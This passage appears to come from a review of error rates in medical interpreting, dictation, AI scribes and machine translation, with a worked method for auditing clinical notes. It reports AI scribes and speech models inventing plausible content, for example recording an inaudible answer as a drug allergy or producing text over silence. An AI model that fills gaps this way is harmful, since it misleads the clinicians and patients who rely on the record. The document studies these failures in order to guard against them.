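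Interests may also have played a part. LingualAI's developers evaluated their own product, and No Barrier has a commercial stake. Feinberg and colleagues had no outside funding and declared no conflict of interest, but Feinberg had previously published on a programme to train interpreters in less common languages and may have expected humans to do better. Both teams blinded their raters, which limits this kind of bias in the ratings but not in the researchers' earlier choices of app, passages and margin.

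The tests also probably understate how well a good interpreter does, because interpreters translated recorded or scripted passages with no patient present and could not ask questions to clear up misunderstandings. However, translating 14 short passages doesn't tire an interpreter as a long shift might.

### When a scribe listens to an interpreted visit

When a hospital uses a scribe and an interpreter in the same visit, the scribe hears everything twice, once in each language. In the planted-error experiment described at the start, Rabotin and colleagues found that each of two scribes copied more than half of an interpreter's 20 scripted mistakes. Whether a scribe copied a mistake depended heavily on whose words the interpreter had got wrong.

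| Whose words the interpreter got wrong | Copied by scribe A | Copied by scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's, interpreted into English | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The clinician's, interpreted into Spanish | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The simplest explanation is that both scribes mostly followed the English, which was the original when the clinician spoke but the interpreter's faulty version when the patient spoke. Rabotin and colleagues think this plausible but incomplete, because scribe A sometimes recovered details from the Spanish, such as a child's yellow crust that the interpreter had left out. They suggest the software may also give some speakers more weight than others.

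Omissions carried over into the notes most often, six of nine with scribe A and seven of nine with scribe B. Each scribe copied four of the seven substitutions and one of the four additions. In one copied substitution, an itching throat in the Spanish became a burning throat in both notes.

The interpreter errors that the scribes did not copy are in some ways more worrying. In one scene the clinician advised two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six. The patient would have gone home with instructions for an overdose, while the record would have shown that they had been told the right thing. An auditor who compared the note with the clinician's English would find no error. In another scene the interpreter dropped the warning not to use a steroid cream for more than ten days, but scribe B's note included it.

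The percentages may already be out of date, because the researchers ran the test in August 2025, one of the two scribes used GPT-4o, and suppliers update their models without notice. The test also used only five acted scenarios, with a human interpreter. If a machine interpreted instead, a scribe that follows the English would copy the machine's version of the patient's words, and the clinician would have no interpreter in the room to ask about a surprising sentence.

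### Written discharge instructions

With written instructions, unlike live speech, somebody can check the translation before the patient gets it. Written instructions also last longer, so a patient may follow a wrong sentence on a discharge sheet for weeks.

Early tests of Google Translate supported checking its output. The Chinese-to-Japanese study cites one that translated counselling information for the 100 most commonly prescribed drugs in the United States. The translations were accurate in 77% of cases for Chinese, 54% for Arabic and 38% for Spanish, and 29% of the errors were clinically significant or potentially life-threatening. The Spanish result shows that machine translation into a widely spoken language can still be unreliable. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* also cites a 2021 study of Google Translate in emergency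 departments as evidence that machine translation was not fit for some medical uses.

Language models have improved on earlier machine translation, but unevenly across languages. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* summarises work by Rao and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT translated better than Google Translate into Spanish but worse into Vietnamese, and poorly into Russian. A hospital that chose ChatGPT because of the Japanese or Spanish results could therefore give its Vietnamese-speaking patients worse translations than Google Translate would.

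Kong and colleagues, cited in the same article, tested machine translation on instructions written for individual patients. They found that most translated sentences were accurate but potentially harmful errors persisted, especially in complex cases and without professional oversight.

Software that translates most sentences correctly can still produce many discharge sheets with errors. If it translates 95% of sentences correctly and errors fall at random, only about 36% of 20-sentence sheets will be error-free. Most of the errors may be trivial, but someone who reads both languages has to check each sheet to find out.

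Quality estimation tools estimate how reliable a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* describes a 2023 study by Mehandru and colleagues in which these tools generally helped physicians judge when to rely on a translation but missed the most clinically severe errors. Automatic checkers for dictated notes have the same weakness. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in a review of AI in multilingual healthcare, warns that efficiency gains can hide errors and shift responsibility among clinicians, translators and health systems.

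### The American rule

The United States has a rule on machine translation in healthcare, and it suits discharge sheets much better than live speech. It belongs to the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes. According to the National Health Law Program (2025), an American advocacy group, it covers virtually every organisation in the healthcare system. The text is in section 92.201 of title 45 of the federal regulations, which eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* reproduces. Paragraph (c) has three parts:

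- Where a patient needs interpretation, the organisation must offer a qualified interpreter.
- Where a patient needs a written translation, it must use a qualified translator.
- If it uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex, technical or not literal.

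Any one of those conditions is enough to require review, and a discharge sheet with drug doses meets at least one. Nguyen (2026) concludes in a law firm's briefing, *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, that many healthcare documents will meet at least one too. A hospital can comply by having a translator correct the software's draft before anyone prints it.

Live speech cannot be reviewed this way, because by the time a qualified translator had checked a sentence, the patient would have heard it and perhaps agreed to something. The wording doesn't fit live speech either. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the American health department explaining the rule, describes machine translation as automated translation that is "text based". A machine interpreter built as a chain of three programs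 translates text in the middle step, but a single model that turns speech directly into speech may not produce any text. It would be strange if the duty of review depended on that difference, which neither patient nor clinician can hear.

Even if the third part doesn't cover live AI speech, the first part still requires the hospital to offer a qualified interpreter. The letter defines one as someone with proven skill in both languages who interprets accurately and impartially, "without changes, omissions, or additions", preserves the tone and emotional level, and follows interpreters' ethical principles, including confidentiality. Software could in theory meet the accuracy requirement, but it is hard to see how it could adhere to a professional code, and Lopez Vera points out that most commercial tools send patients' speech to outside servers. Nguyen says that the rule neither clearly includes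 nor clearly excludes AI interpreting, but that in practice AI can't replace a qualified human where the law requires meaningful access. No Barrier similarly tells its own customers that AI alone can't replace a qualified interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related situations.

The rule requires the hospital to offer an interpreter, but a patient who knows that a qualified one is available may choose an app instead. It is less clear what the hospital must then do for the patient, because any language service the rule requires must also be accurate, timely and protective of privacy. An offer is hardly timely if the patient would have to wait several hours for the interpreter.

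The letter allows an exception in emergencies. A paramedic with no other language help may use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. The letter also says hospitals should warn patients about possible errors in machine translations that don't need review, though the rule doesn't require this warning. Nguyen notes that when the department wrote the rule in May 2024, it decided not to require human review of every machine translation or notice to patients when one is used. The letter explains the department's view of the law and doesn't bind the public.

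The rule also sets technical standards for remote human interpreters, including audio without lags or irregular pauses. These standards don't apply directly to software, but LingualAI's average delay of 9.7 seconds suggests how far a machine interpreter may be from meeting them.

### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The language provisions were still in force as of 20 July 2026, and there is no sign that the health department (HHS) has amended them since. On 1 June 2026, HHS announced that it would not enforce parts of the 2024 rule because a federal court in Mississippi had struck them down. Those parts concerned gender identity. HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections against national origin discrimination, which are the legal basis for language access.

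In July the department removed "disparate impact" from its regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Under disparate impact, a policy can count as discrimination because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that the changes apply only to Title VI. They remove one argument that a patient harmed by poor language services might have used, but they don't change the duties to offer an interpreter and review machine translations.

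Some states have added their own rules. Nguyen lists a Texas law that requires disclosure when a provider uses AI in healthcare, and a California law that requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. A California bill, AB 1242, would have addressed live interpreting more directly by stating that AI without human review is not a "qualified interpreter". According to CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025), a committee held the bill on 13 August 2026 without passing it on.

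## How the errors compare, and who catches them

Human interpreters, dictation software, speech models, AI scribes and machine interpreters all lose, change and add content, but they differ in what triggers the errors and who can notice them. Each percentage in the table is a share of all the errors a study found.

| | Commonest error | What provokes it | How it looks to a reader or listener | Who can notice at the time | Does the same fault recur everywhere? |
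|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human interpreter | Omission (52% in the 2003 study) | Little training; a relative who thinks they know the answer | Fluent speech | The interpreter, or anyone present who knows both languages | Mostly not |
| Dictation software | Omission (35% in the drafts) | Unclear pronunciation, similar-sounding words, spoken commands | Sometimes garbled, sometimes a plausible wrong drug | The clinician who dictated it | Partly: users share the software but not the voice |
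| Speech model | Misheard words; invented sentences are rarer | Noise for misheard words, silence and long pauses for inventions | A complete sentence, sometimes plainly out of place | Usually nobody, because few people see the transcript | Yes, with the same model and settings |
| AI scribe | Omission in human audits (54% to 86%) | Inaudible answers, empty template sections, changes of mind | Polished clinical prose | The clinician at sign-off, from memory | Yes, among users of one product, until an update |
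| Machine interpreter | No reliable ranking; omissions, wrong drug names and reversed meanings all occur | Less common languages, long passages, very short answers | A confident synthetic voice | The patient, if the sentence makes no sense | Yes, for the same product and language |

The five can't be ranked by accuracy from these figures, because researchers counted in different units, such as errors per visit for interpreters and errors per 100 words for dictation. Fox and colleagues found an error in 31.3% of scribe notes, close to the 33.3% of passages that Google Translate got clinically wrong, but a note covers a whole consultation and the passages had at most 140 words. Comparisons are safe only between renderings that one team scored in the same way, as in the test of Google Translate against interpreters.

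### Filling gaps

People add content too, but usually in response to something. The interpreter who said a patient had had chest pain for a week was answering the doctor's question, and so was the family friend who denied a child's drug allergies. Silence can cause Whisper to produce a sentence, and nothing in the interpreter studies resembles this. When transcriptionists in the study by Zhou and colleagues could not make out a word, they typed question marks.

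The contrast is weaker for notes. Scribes fill gaps, as when one turned an inaudible answer into an aspirin allergy, but clinicians also write things that nobody quite said. For a companion paper, Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in the British notes. Some notes stated a doctor's guess as fact, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The models probably required more detail than a busy clinician would write, so the totals are likely too high. Even so, a clinician's note is a poor standard for judging a scribe.

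### Signalling doubt

An interpreter who is unsure can stop and ask, as the one who checked the dose of Robitussin did, but a speech model or AI scribe usually presents its guesses in the same form as the rest of its output. Whisper produces confidence scores, but they are little help because clinics rarely see them.

Untrained interpreters often lack this advantage because they answer for the patient instead of asking. Marking a doubtful passage also helps only if someone checks it, and some physicians signed dictated notes without resolving the transcriptionist's question marks.

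### Shared faults and independent ones

In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners, 86% of the 141 respondents who used a scribe used Heidi. Because one product is so widely used, any sentence that Heidi tends to mishandle is at risk in most of these doctors' consultations.

Suppose a dangerous fault has a 1% chance of affecting any one clinic. Among 100 clinics whose faults are independent, one will have it on average, and the chance that all do is practically zero. If all 100 use the same product and the fault lies in the product, there is a 99% chance that no clinic has it and a 1% chance that every clinic does. The average is still one, but a clinic can't discover the shared fault by comparing its notes with a neighbour's, because the neighbour's notes have it too.

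Nobody seems to have measured how often different interpreters make the same errors. Some errors are clearly shared, because words such as "intoxicado" can mislead anyone with the same partial knowledge of Spanish. But when an interpreter misremembers a dose, the error is limited to that encounter.

Software faults are also less uniform than the example assumes. Whisper invented different sentences for the same recording in April and May 2023. The two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested differed in their types of error by more than chance would explain. Updates also change products, and an English health service report quoted in *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) found that suppliers' accuracy was "not consistent over time". Software therefore tends to fail in the same circumstances rather than repeat identical errors, and an update can remove that tendency or introduce another.

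Different companies' products share some faults. Two of the three scribes in the census by Fox and colleagues recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In an example from Rabotin and colleagues, a clinician asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood, but the interpreter asked the patient only about the blood. The patient said no, and both scribes recorded that the patient had denied black stools as well.

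AI checkers also share a weakness in detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI checker pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was an addition or an alteration, the checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would achieve 50%. Two of the versions did somewhat better when rerun with another company's model, but showed the same gap. Adding a second AI model to check the first is therefore a weak safeguard against missing facts.

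The checkers improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The two methods that worked this way caught 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of the sound notes. Both did badly when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

An error can also spread through a patient's record over time. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added AI-written material to old hospital records and had language models summarise them. Possible diagnoses that the record did not support carried over into the summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries agreed with the automated evaluator on 22. Because the inserted text was synthetic, the experiment can't show how often this happens in today's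 records.

One advantage of shared faults is that a single correction can reach every user, whereas an interpreting service has to train its interpreters one at a time. A single update of Whisper by OpenAI in late 2023 seems to have removed many invented passages.

### Fluent errors

A physician who reads "neck veins are evaluated" where they dictated a follow-up appointment can tell that something went wrong. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the American physician Rebecca Andrews described a harder case. Her patient said she could perhaps try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded the patient as a vegetarian. Andrews said wrong inferences like this are difficult to catch in a routine review, as is a "do" in place of a "don't". Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that scribes tend to fill gaps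 with plausible language, which can also hide an omission.

This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect, because no experiment described here gave the same clinicians fluent and garbled versions of the same error. In the dictation study, physicians did not correct the oxycodone order, which read normally without "as needed", but some also signed notes that still contained rows of question marks. Fluency makes errors harder to see only for people who read the note.

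### What clinicians miss when they review drafts

In a 2025 experiment, Biro's team gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained an error or a harmful omission. At least 13 physicians missed each of the four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

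Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. If that is the range across the four drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each one unedited. Since 13 to 15 let each error through, at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. The share of words clinicians change is therefore a weak sign of careful review, although unedited notes, which made up 14.9% of notes at UC Davis Health, may still help identify physicians who have stopped checking.

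Physicians in this experiment caught omissions and wrong statements at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third, as Fox and colleagues point out. Omissions are often said to be harder to spot, but with only four faulty drafts, the result is weak evidence against that view. AI checkers miss nearly all omissions, and the result does suggest that this may not be true of people.

The physicians in the experiment had never met the patients, whereas clinicians reviewing notes from their own consultations can check them against memory. But that memory may be getting worse. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes a review of 27 articles, which found reports of clinicians who did not recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. The researchers link this to clinicians handing over the mental work of writing notes.

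Other experiments gave reviewers more help and found higher detection rates. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, collected 75 clinician reviews of AI summaries of medical documents. Without assistance, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. When software marked source sentences that the summary had probably left out, they found 60.3% themselves and took no longer. The paper also reports 79.0% "coverage", which presumably includes omissions that the software marked but the clinician did not pick up. An attentive reader could reach that figure with the tool, but these clinicians' own performance was closer to 60.3%.

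The marks are practical only if there are few of them. The software marked 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts but more than 60% in long hospital records, which leaves the reviewer with most of the document to read.

In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, twelve radiologists caught an average of 62% of the words missing from reports, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. Catching a missing word is easier than noticing that a note omits a symptom, because a missing word often leaves a sentence that doesn't make sense.

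### Time and trust

Clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, according to the review by O'Kane and colleagues. At 20 patients a day, editing would take an hour and a half. Andrews told TechTarget that reviewing notes now takes up the time that scribes save, and she worries that employers who expect greater efficiency will leave clinicians too little time to check.

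Atiku analysed 74 official documents, 13 of them directly about scribes, and found that they treat the clinician's review as the main safeguard but often don't specify how to do it or how long it should take. He calls the result a "drafting fiction", in which text counts as provisional until a clinician approves it, whether or not the clinician has the means to check it properly.

Concern about time pressure rests on limited evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested people working with AI advice in pathology, some of it wrong. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the consequences worse when they did. The researchers say that the way they simulated time pressure may have influenced the result. Time limits in an experiment also poorly reproduce the pressure of a busy clinic.

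Trust seems to reduce checking. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, who regularly used generative AI for documentation, mostly ChatGPT. They said they checked an average of 70% of the drafts line by line, and 36 of them had met an error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, with a correlation of −0.31. This link is modest and could run the other way, since people who check less may see fewer errors and so keep their trust. People also tend to overstate how carefully they check.

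### Can an edited draft beat an unaided note?

A draft with errors may still lead to a better record than a tired clinician would write alone. The University of Washington reported that clinicians outscored 11 AI scribes, but that comparison used unedited AI notes, so it doesn't test this. O'Kane and colleagues report that approval was highest for notes that clinicians drafted with AI, but readers can approve of a note that contains a plausible error. In the survey of British general practitioners, 55% of scribe users rated the output better than standard notes. Nearly a third of users also saw errors often or always, so the favorable ratings can't be explained simply by doctors failing to notice errors.

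A rough calculation shows that the same AI scribe can improve the record in one clinic and damage it in another, depending on how well clinicians review its notes. In the comparison published by the scribe company Suki, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. To bring the AI notes down to 20%, clinicians would have to correct about 35% of the notes that contained a hallucination. Physicians in Biro's study caught about a third of faulty drafts, which would make the two rates almost equal. At the 50% that Bedi and colleagues measured for omissions, about 16% of the edited AI notes would still contain a hallucination. These rates come from different tasks, and the calculation ignores omissions and any mistakes that clinicians add while editing.

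With dictation, transcriptionists with access to the audio made the larger difference, removing 91% of the clinically significant errors before physicians saw the notes. Notes from scribes usually get no equivalent check.

### Proven harm and who answers for it

Most of the errors described so far are potential harms. The proven injuries mostly follow human mistakes, as in the cases of Willie Ramirez and Sharron Juno and the malpractice claims over language barriers. These cases are better evidence of the dangers of missing or untrained interpreters and unsigned documents than of errors by qualified interpreters.

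The record for AI scribes is much thinner. According to *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026), no public malpractice cases were tied to them as of September 2026. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Brady that this "doesn't mean there are zero". The Next Web reported errors in which patients in England received wrong information, but the accounts don't describe a physical injury. The closest British case is the misdiagnosis linked to Anima Health's software. There also seems to be no public claim over a machine interpreter's error.

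The absence of cases is weak evidence of safety. Juno's case took more than four years to reach a verdict, and most scribes have been in wide use for less time. Settlements are often confidential. To sue, a patient must also discover that the note was wrong, and a doctor who acted on it may never learn why the treatment failed.

The lawsuits that do concern scribes have been about the recordings. Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (November 2026) reported a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The suit alleges that the hospital let its supplier, Abridge, take recordings of patients offsite and use them to improve Abridge's products, but it does not claim that a note was inaccurate.

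Clinicians are responsible for errors in notes they sign, even if AI drafted them, according to the experts Brady interviewed. Suppliers' share of that responsibility is unsettled, and Medical Economics (2026) calls the area "uncharted legal territory". The transcription company and a subcontractor settled with Juno's family. This suggests that a scribe supplier could also face a claim, though a settlement doesn't establish a legal rule. Supplier contracts may shift the cost back to the hospital or practice.

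A patient who does sue may struggle to prove what was said. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, a Washington State judge ruled that patients have no right to the audio an AI scribe records in the exam room, reasoning that it serves administrative purposes and resembles handwritten notes. The ruling is one of the first of its kind in the United States, and other courts may decide differently. Where it applies, the signed note may be the only surviving account of the consultation, even if the patient disputes its accuracy.

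## Setting a fidelity standard and sampling for audit

Clinicians miss many of the errors in the drafts they approve, so a signature doesn't show that a note is accurate. To measure accuracy, a clinic has to compare a sample of its notes or interpreted visits with what people said. It also has to decide beforehand how many errors are too many, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds.

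### What existing standards measure

ISO 21998, *Interpreting services* (2020), is the international standard for healthcare interpreting. It requires interpreters to have ten competences, including proficiency in their languages and knowledge of patient safety, and lists the duties of the organisations that supply them. It recommends documenting language skills and interpreting skills separately, which is useful for hospitals that ask bilingual staff to interpret, because someone can speak two languages well and still interpret badly. None of the standard's headings deals with counting errors in real encounters, so a hospital could hire only interpreters who meet it and still not know how often they get a dose wrong. ISO is developing a second edition.

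The American standards of 2005 have a stricter aim, which NCIHC describes as letting the other parties "know precisely what each speaker has said". *Prompts and Examples*, part of NCIHC's draft revision, adds the practical habits of asking doctors to spell unfamiliar drug names, asking speakers to repeat what the interpreter didn't hear clearly, and openly correcting mistakes. One prompt is "Did I make any errors?" An interpreter who has misunderstood a word without noticing will answer no, so this prompt can't replace an error count by someone else.

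*Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025), a toolkit from the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), gives medical transcriptionists a numerical standard. It deducts three points for a critical error, such as a wrong drug, dose or side of the body, one point for a noncritical error, and half a point or less for a minor slip. The recommended minimum score is 98.

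Whether a report passes depends on the scoring method. The Joint Commission's *Quick Safety Issue 12* (2015) reprints an example from the toolkit's first edition, in which a doctor dictated 40 mg of Lasix and the transcript had 400 mg. If the reviewer subtracts error points from 100, that report scores 97 and fails. The toolkit's other method divides the error points by the number of lines, so the same error passes in any report of at least 150 lines. AHDI acknowledges this weakness.

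Suppliers can gain from the choice of scoring method. Kivi, quoted in the trade magazine For The Record, said suppliers' scores "drop dramatically" when reviewers apply the toolkit's rules. Kivi cited reported scores of 99.2 and 99.7 as evidence, because whole-number deductions from 100 can't produce them. That is true of a single report, but an average over several could reach either figure.

The toolkit's rule about inaudible words may be more useful to a clinic than its scores. A transcriptionist who can't make out a word must leave a blank rather than guess. The scribe that recorded an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy did the opposite. A clinic could require any scribe it buys to follow the rule.

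Error scores don't measure whether a patient understood a translation. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a proposal by Stanford University researchers, published in February 2026, to test this directly. Under the proposal, patients who read a machine translation should understand it at least as well as patients who read a certified human translation. A test might check whether patients can identify which behaviours are safe after reading their discharge instructions.

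The researchers want stricter thresholds for high-stakes content, such as instructions for drugs where a mistake could kill. Languages with little digital text, such as Haitian Creole, would need independent trials before clinical use, while a well-studied combination of model and language, such as GPT-4o and Spanish, would mainly need monitoring. They also want every such study listed in a public register, so that nobody can publish only the favourable ones.

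Testing patients' comprehension would catch a correct translation that is too difficult for them, but it could miss a clear one that is wrong. A patient told to take Tylenol every four hours instead of every six will understand the instruction, and the test exposes the mistake only if the answer key comes from the original English. Average comprehension would also hardly change if one discharge sheet in 200 contained a fatal error.

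### A workable standard

The table sets out a standard that a clinic could apply to scribes, dictation and interpreting. The percentages are judgements, chosen partly because a clinic can test them. No study has established what error rate is safe.

| What to measure | Suggested limit |
|---|---|
| Signed notes or interpreted visits with a wrong critical item | Aim for none, and show that the rate is below 1% |
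| Clips without speech for which the system writes text | Aim for none, and show that the rate is below 0.1% |
| Other clinically significant errors, per note or visit | A separate limit, based on the clinic's own earlier records |
| The same errors in the human service being replaced | The new service must be no worse |
| All of the above by language, accent and speech impairment | The same limits for each group |

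Critical items need their own limit because an average hides rare, serious errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues had a model check each note against a list of about 38 facts from the consultation. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with a planted omission covered 92.9%. A coverage cut-off that wrongly flagged 2.1% of the complete notes caught 7.6% of the faulty ones. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact, based on the same model verdicts, caught 20.6% of the faulty notes with no more false alarms.

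Reviewers also need a written definition of a critical error. Without written definitions, two models grading the importance of details agreed barely more often than they would by chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.66 with a written rubric, although that test used a different pair of models and more items. The reviewer's instruction should also stay the same between audits, since Fox and colleagues raised the share of errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0% by changing only the instruction.

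Many human services would fail the 1% limit. In the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, six errors in drug names and doses remained in 217 signed notes, so as many as 2.8% of the notes had one. A clinic that applied only this limit might reject a scribe and go back to worse notes. If the clinic also compares the scribe with the old service, it can keep one that fails the limit but is more accurate than the old notes, and add a check such as reading medicines and allergies back to the patient. It still needs the limit, because a poor scribe could pass the comparison if the old service was also poor.

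The 1% limit reflects what an audit of ordinary size can rule out, and meeting it doesn't excuse staff from dealing with the errors they find. A hospital group that signs 50,000 notes a year could meet the limit and still have almost 500 notes with a wrong drug, dose or allergy. Hospitals can test a tighter limit by pooling their audits. Ten hospitals that each check 300 notes have 3,000 between them, enough to test for a rate of 0.1%, provided they use the same version of the product and the same definitions.

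A clinic can set a tight limit on text produced over silence because testing for it takes little work, since nobody has to read a note. A technician can record empty consulting rooms, typing and printers, run the recordings through the system and count the outputs that contain words. Three thousand ten-second clips amount to about eight hours of audio.

If a visit contains 20 such pauses, though, a rate of 0.1% per clip means invented text in about 2% of visits. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of visits are affected would take about 60,000 clips with no invented text, or 167 hours of audio, which software can process unattended. The test should also include short spoken answers, such as "no" and "mm-hm", because a model can pass a silence test by producing less text, as the Malay version of Whisper did.

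The same reviewers should score the old and new services by the same rules, ideally without knowing which is which. If 10% of the old notes and 5% of the new ones contain a clinically significant error, a clinic needs about 430 notes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A machine interpreter should be compared with a qualified interpreter, at least where the law requires the hospital to offer one, because a relative such as the patient's daughter would be too low a standard.

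Results by group matter because the largest group dominates the overall rate. Suppose 950 of 1,000 visits are in English and 1% of those contain a grave error, while the other 50 are in Burmese and 20% of them do. The overall rate is just under 2%, which obscures the much higher rate among Burmese visits. Most clinics have too little data to detect small differences between groups. Koenecke and colleagues used 13,140 segments to find a gap of half a percentage point between people with aphasia and the control group. A clinic with few patients in a group can still review all of their visits, which would show a difference as large as the one in the example.

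### How many notes to check

If a share p of notes contains a grave error, the chance that a random sample of n notes includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers find no grave errors in a random sample of 300 notes, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

The table applies the rule to several sample sizes. The last column assumes that a reviewer needs 25 minutes to listen to a 15-minute visit and compare it with the note.

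| Notes checked, no errors found | Upper limit if reviewers catch every error | Upper limit if they catch 60% | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 17% | 13 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 42 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% | 125 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 417 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 1,250 hours |

If an audit of n notes finds one error, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 4.7/n. One bad note in 300 is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as 1.6%, and a clinic would need about 475 notes with only one error to keep the upper limit below 1%.

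A sample that seems large can miss a rare error. The pilot by Taylor and colleagues covered 356 notes. If one note in 1,000 contains a grave error, a random sample of that size has a 70% chance of containing none (0.999³⁵⁶ = 0.70). A clinic that found no grave errors in 356 notes could still have one every few days.

Those 356 notes came from at most 30 physicians, and notes by the same person tend to resemble each other. One physician may check every dose, while another signs whatever appears. Statisticians measure the resemblance with a correlation, which is 0 if a physician's notes are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they are all the same in this respect. The sample then loses value by a factor of

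1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of notes per physician and r is the correlation. With 30 physicians, m is about 11.9. With a correlation of 0.1, which is an assumption, the factor is about 2.09, and the 356 notes are worth about 171 independent ones.

Each additional note from the same clinician adds less information. With a correlation of 0.1 between notes from the same physician, 30 physicians can't provide the equivalent of more than 300 independent notes, however many they write. It is therefore better to check a few notes from each of many clinicians than many notes from a few. This correction matters when the clinicians represent a larger group, as volunteers in a pilot do. It isn't needed if the 30 are the clinic's entire staff and the clinic draws notes at random from all their work.

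Reviewers also miss errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them in effect checks only 60% of the sample, which raises the upper limit from 3/n to 5/n. A 60% catch rate is realistic for omissions, since clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues caught about that share with software that marked likely gaps. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught only about a third of the faulty ones, which would raise the limit to 9/n.

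The corrections for clustering and the 60% catch rate multiply. With both applied, detecting no errors in 356 notes would show only that the true rate was probably below 2.9%, compared with 0.8% under the simple rule.

A clinic can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in some of the notes they check. It should also include sound notes with false reports of an error, to test whether reviewers reject those reports. The clinicians' checks for Fox and colleagues included no such examples. To keep reviewers consistent, AHDI suggests that a manager have them all score the same three or four documents separately, then discuss the differences as a group.

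### Random and targeted samples

At 25 minutes a note, a random sample is an expensive way to look for rare faults. A clinic can find more of them by choosing the notes most likely to contain one:

- visits with long pauses, since Whisper invented text far more often when 30 seconds of noise followed the speech than when one second did
- transcripts with text at times when a voice activity detector found no speech
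- notes that mention drugs new to the clinic or its software
- visits in less common languages or with an interpreter
- telephone visits with findings from a physical examination
- notes that the clinician signed without any changes

A clinic needs a random sample of notes to estimate how often faults occur, and a targeted sample to find faults the random sample may miss. The targeted sample can't give the overall rate by itself because reviewers chose its notes for being risky. The clinic can combine the two samples if it knows how likely each note was to be selected.

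Suppose a clinic writes 10,000 notes a year and its software flags 500 of them for one of these reasons. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged notes and find 20 with a serious error. They also check 300 randomly chosen notes from the 9,500 unflagged ones and find three with a serious error.

| | Notes in the year | Notes checked | Grave errors found | Notes each checked note represents | Estimated errors in the year |
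|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 300 | 3 | 31.7 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 23 | | 145 |

The estimated rate is 145 in 10,000, or 1.45%. If the clinic ignored the weights and divided 23 by 500, it would report 4.6%, more than three times as much, and would appear to get worse whenever it improved its targeting.

The flagged notes were ten times as likely to contain a grave error, but about two thirds of the errors were in unflagged notes, so reading every flagged note would still miss most of them. Most of the uncertainty also comes from the unflagged notes, because the estimate of 95 is based on only three errors. Extra reviewing time should go to flagged notes if the clinic wants to find and correct errors, and to unflagged notes if it wants a better estimate of the error rate.

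Clinicians should not be able to predict which notes will be in the random part of an audit sample. AHDI describes a common method in which reviewers take documents whose record numbers end in 5 or 3. This works if the numbers are arbitrary, but clinicians who know the rule can take more care with those notes. Having software select notes at random after clinicians have signed them avoids this problem.

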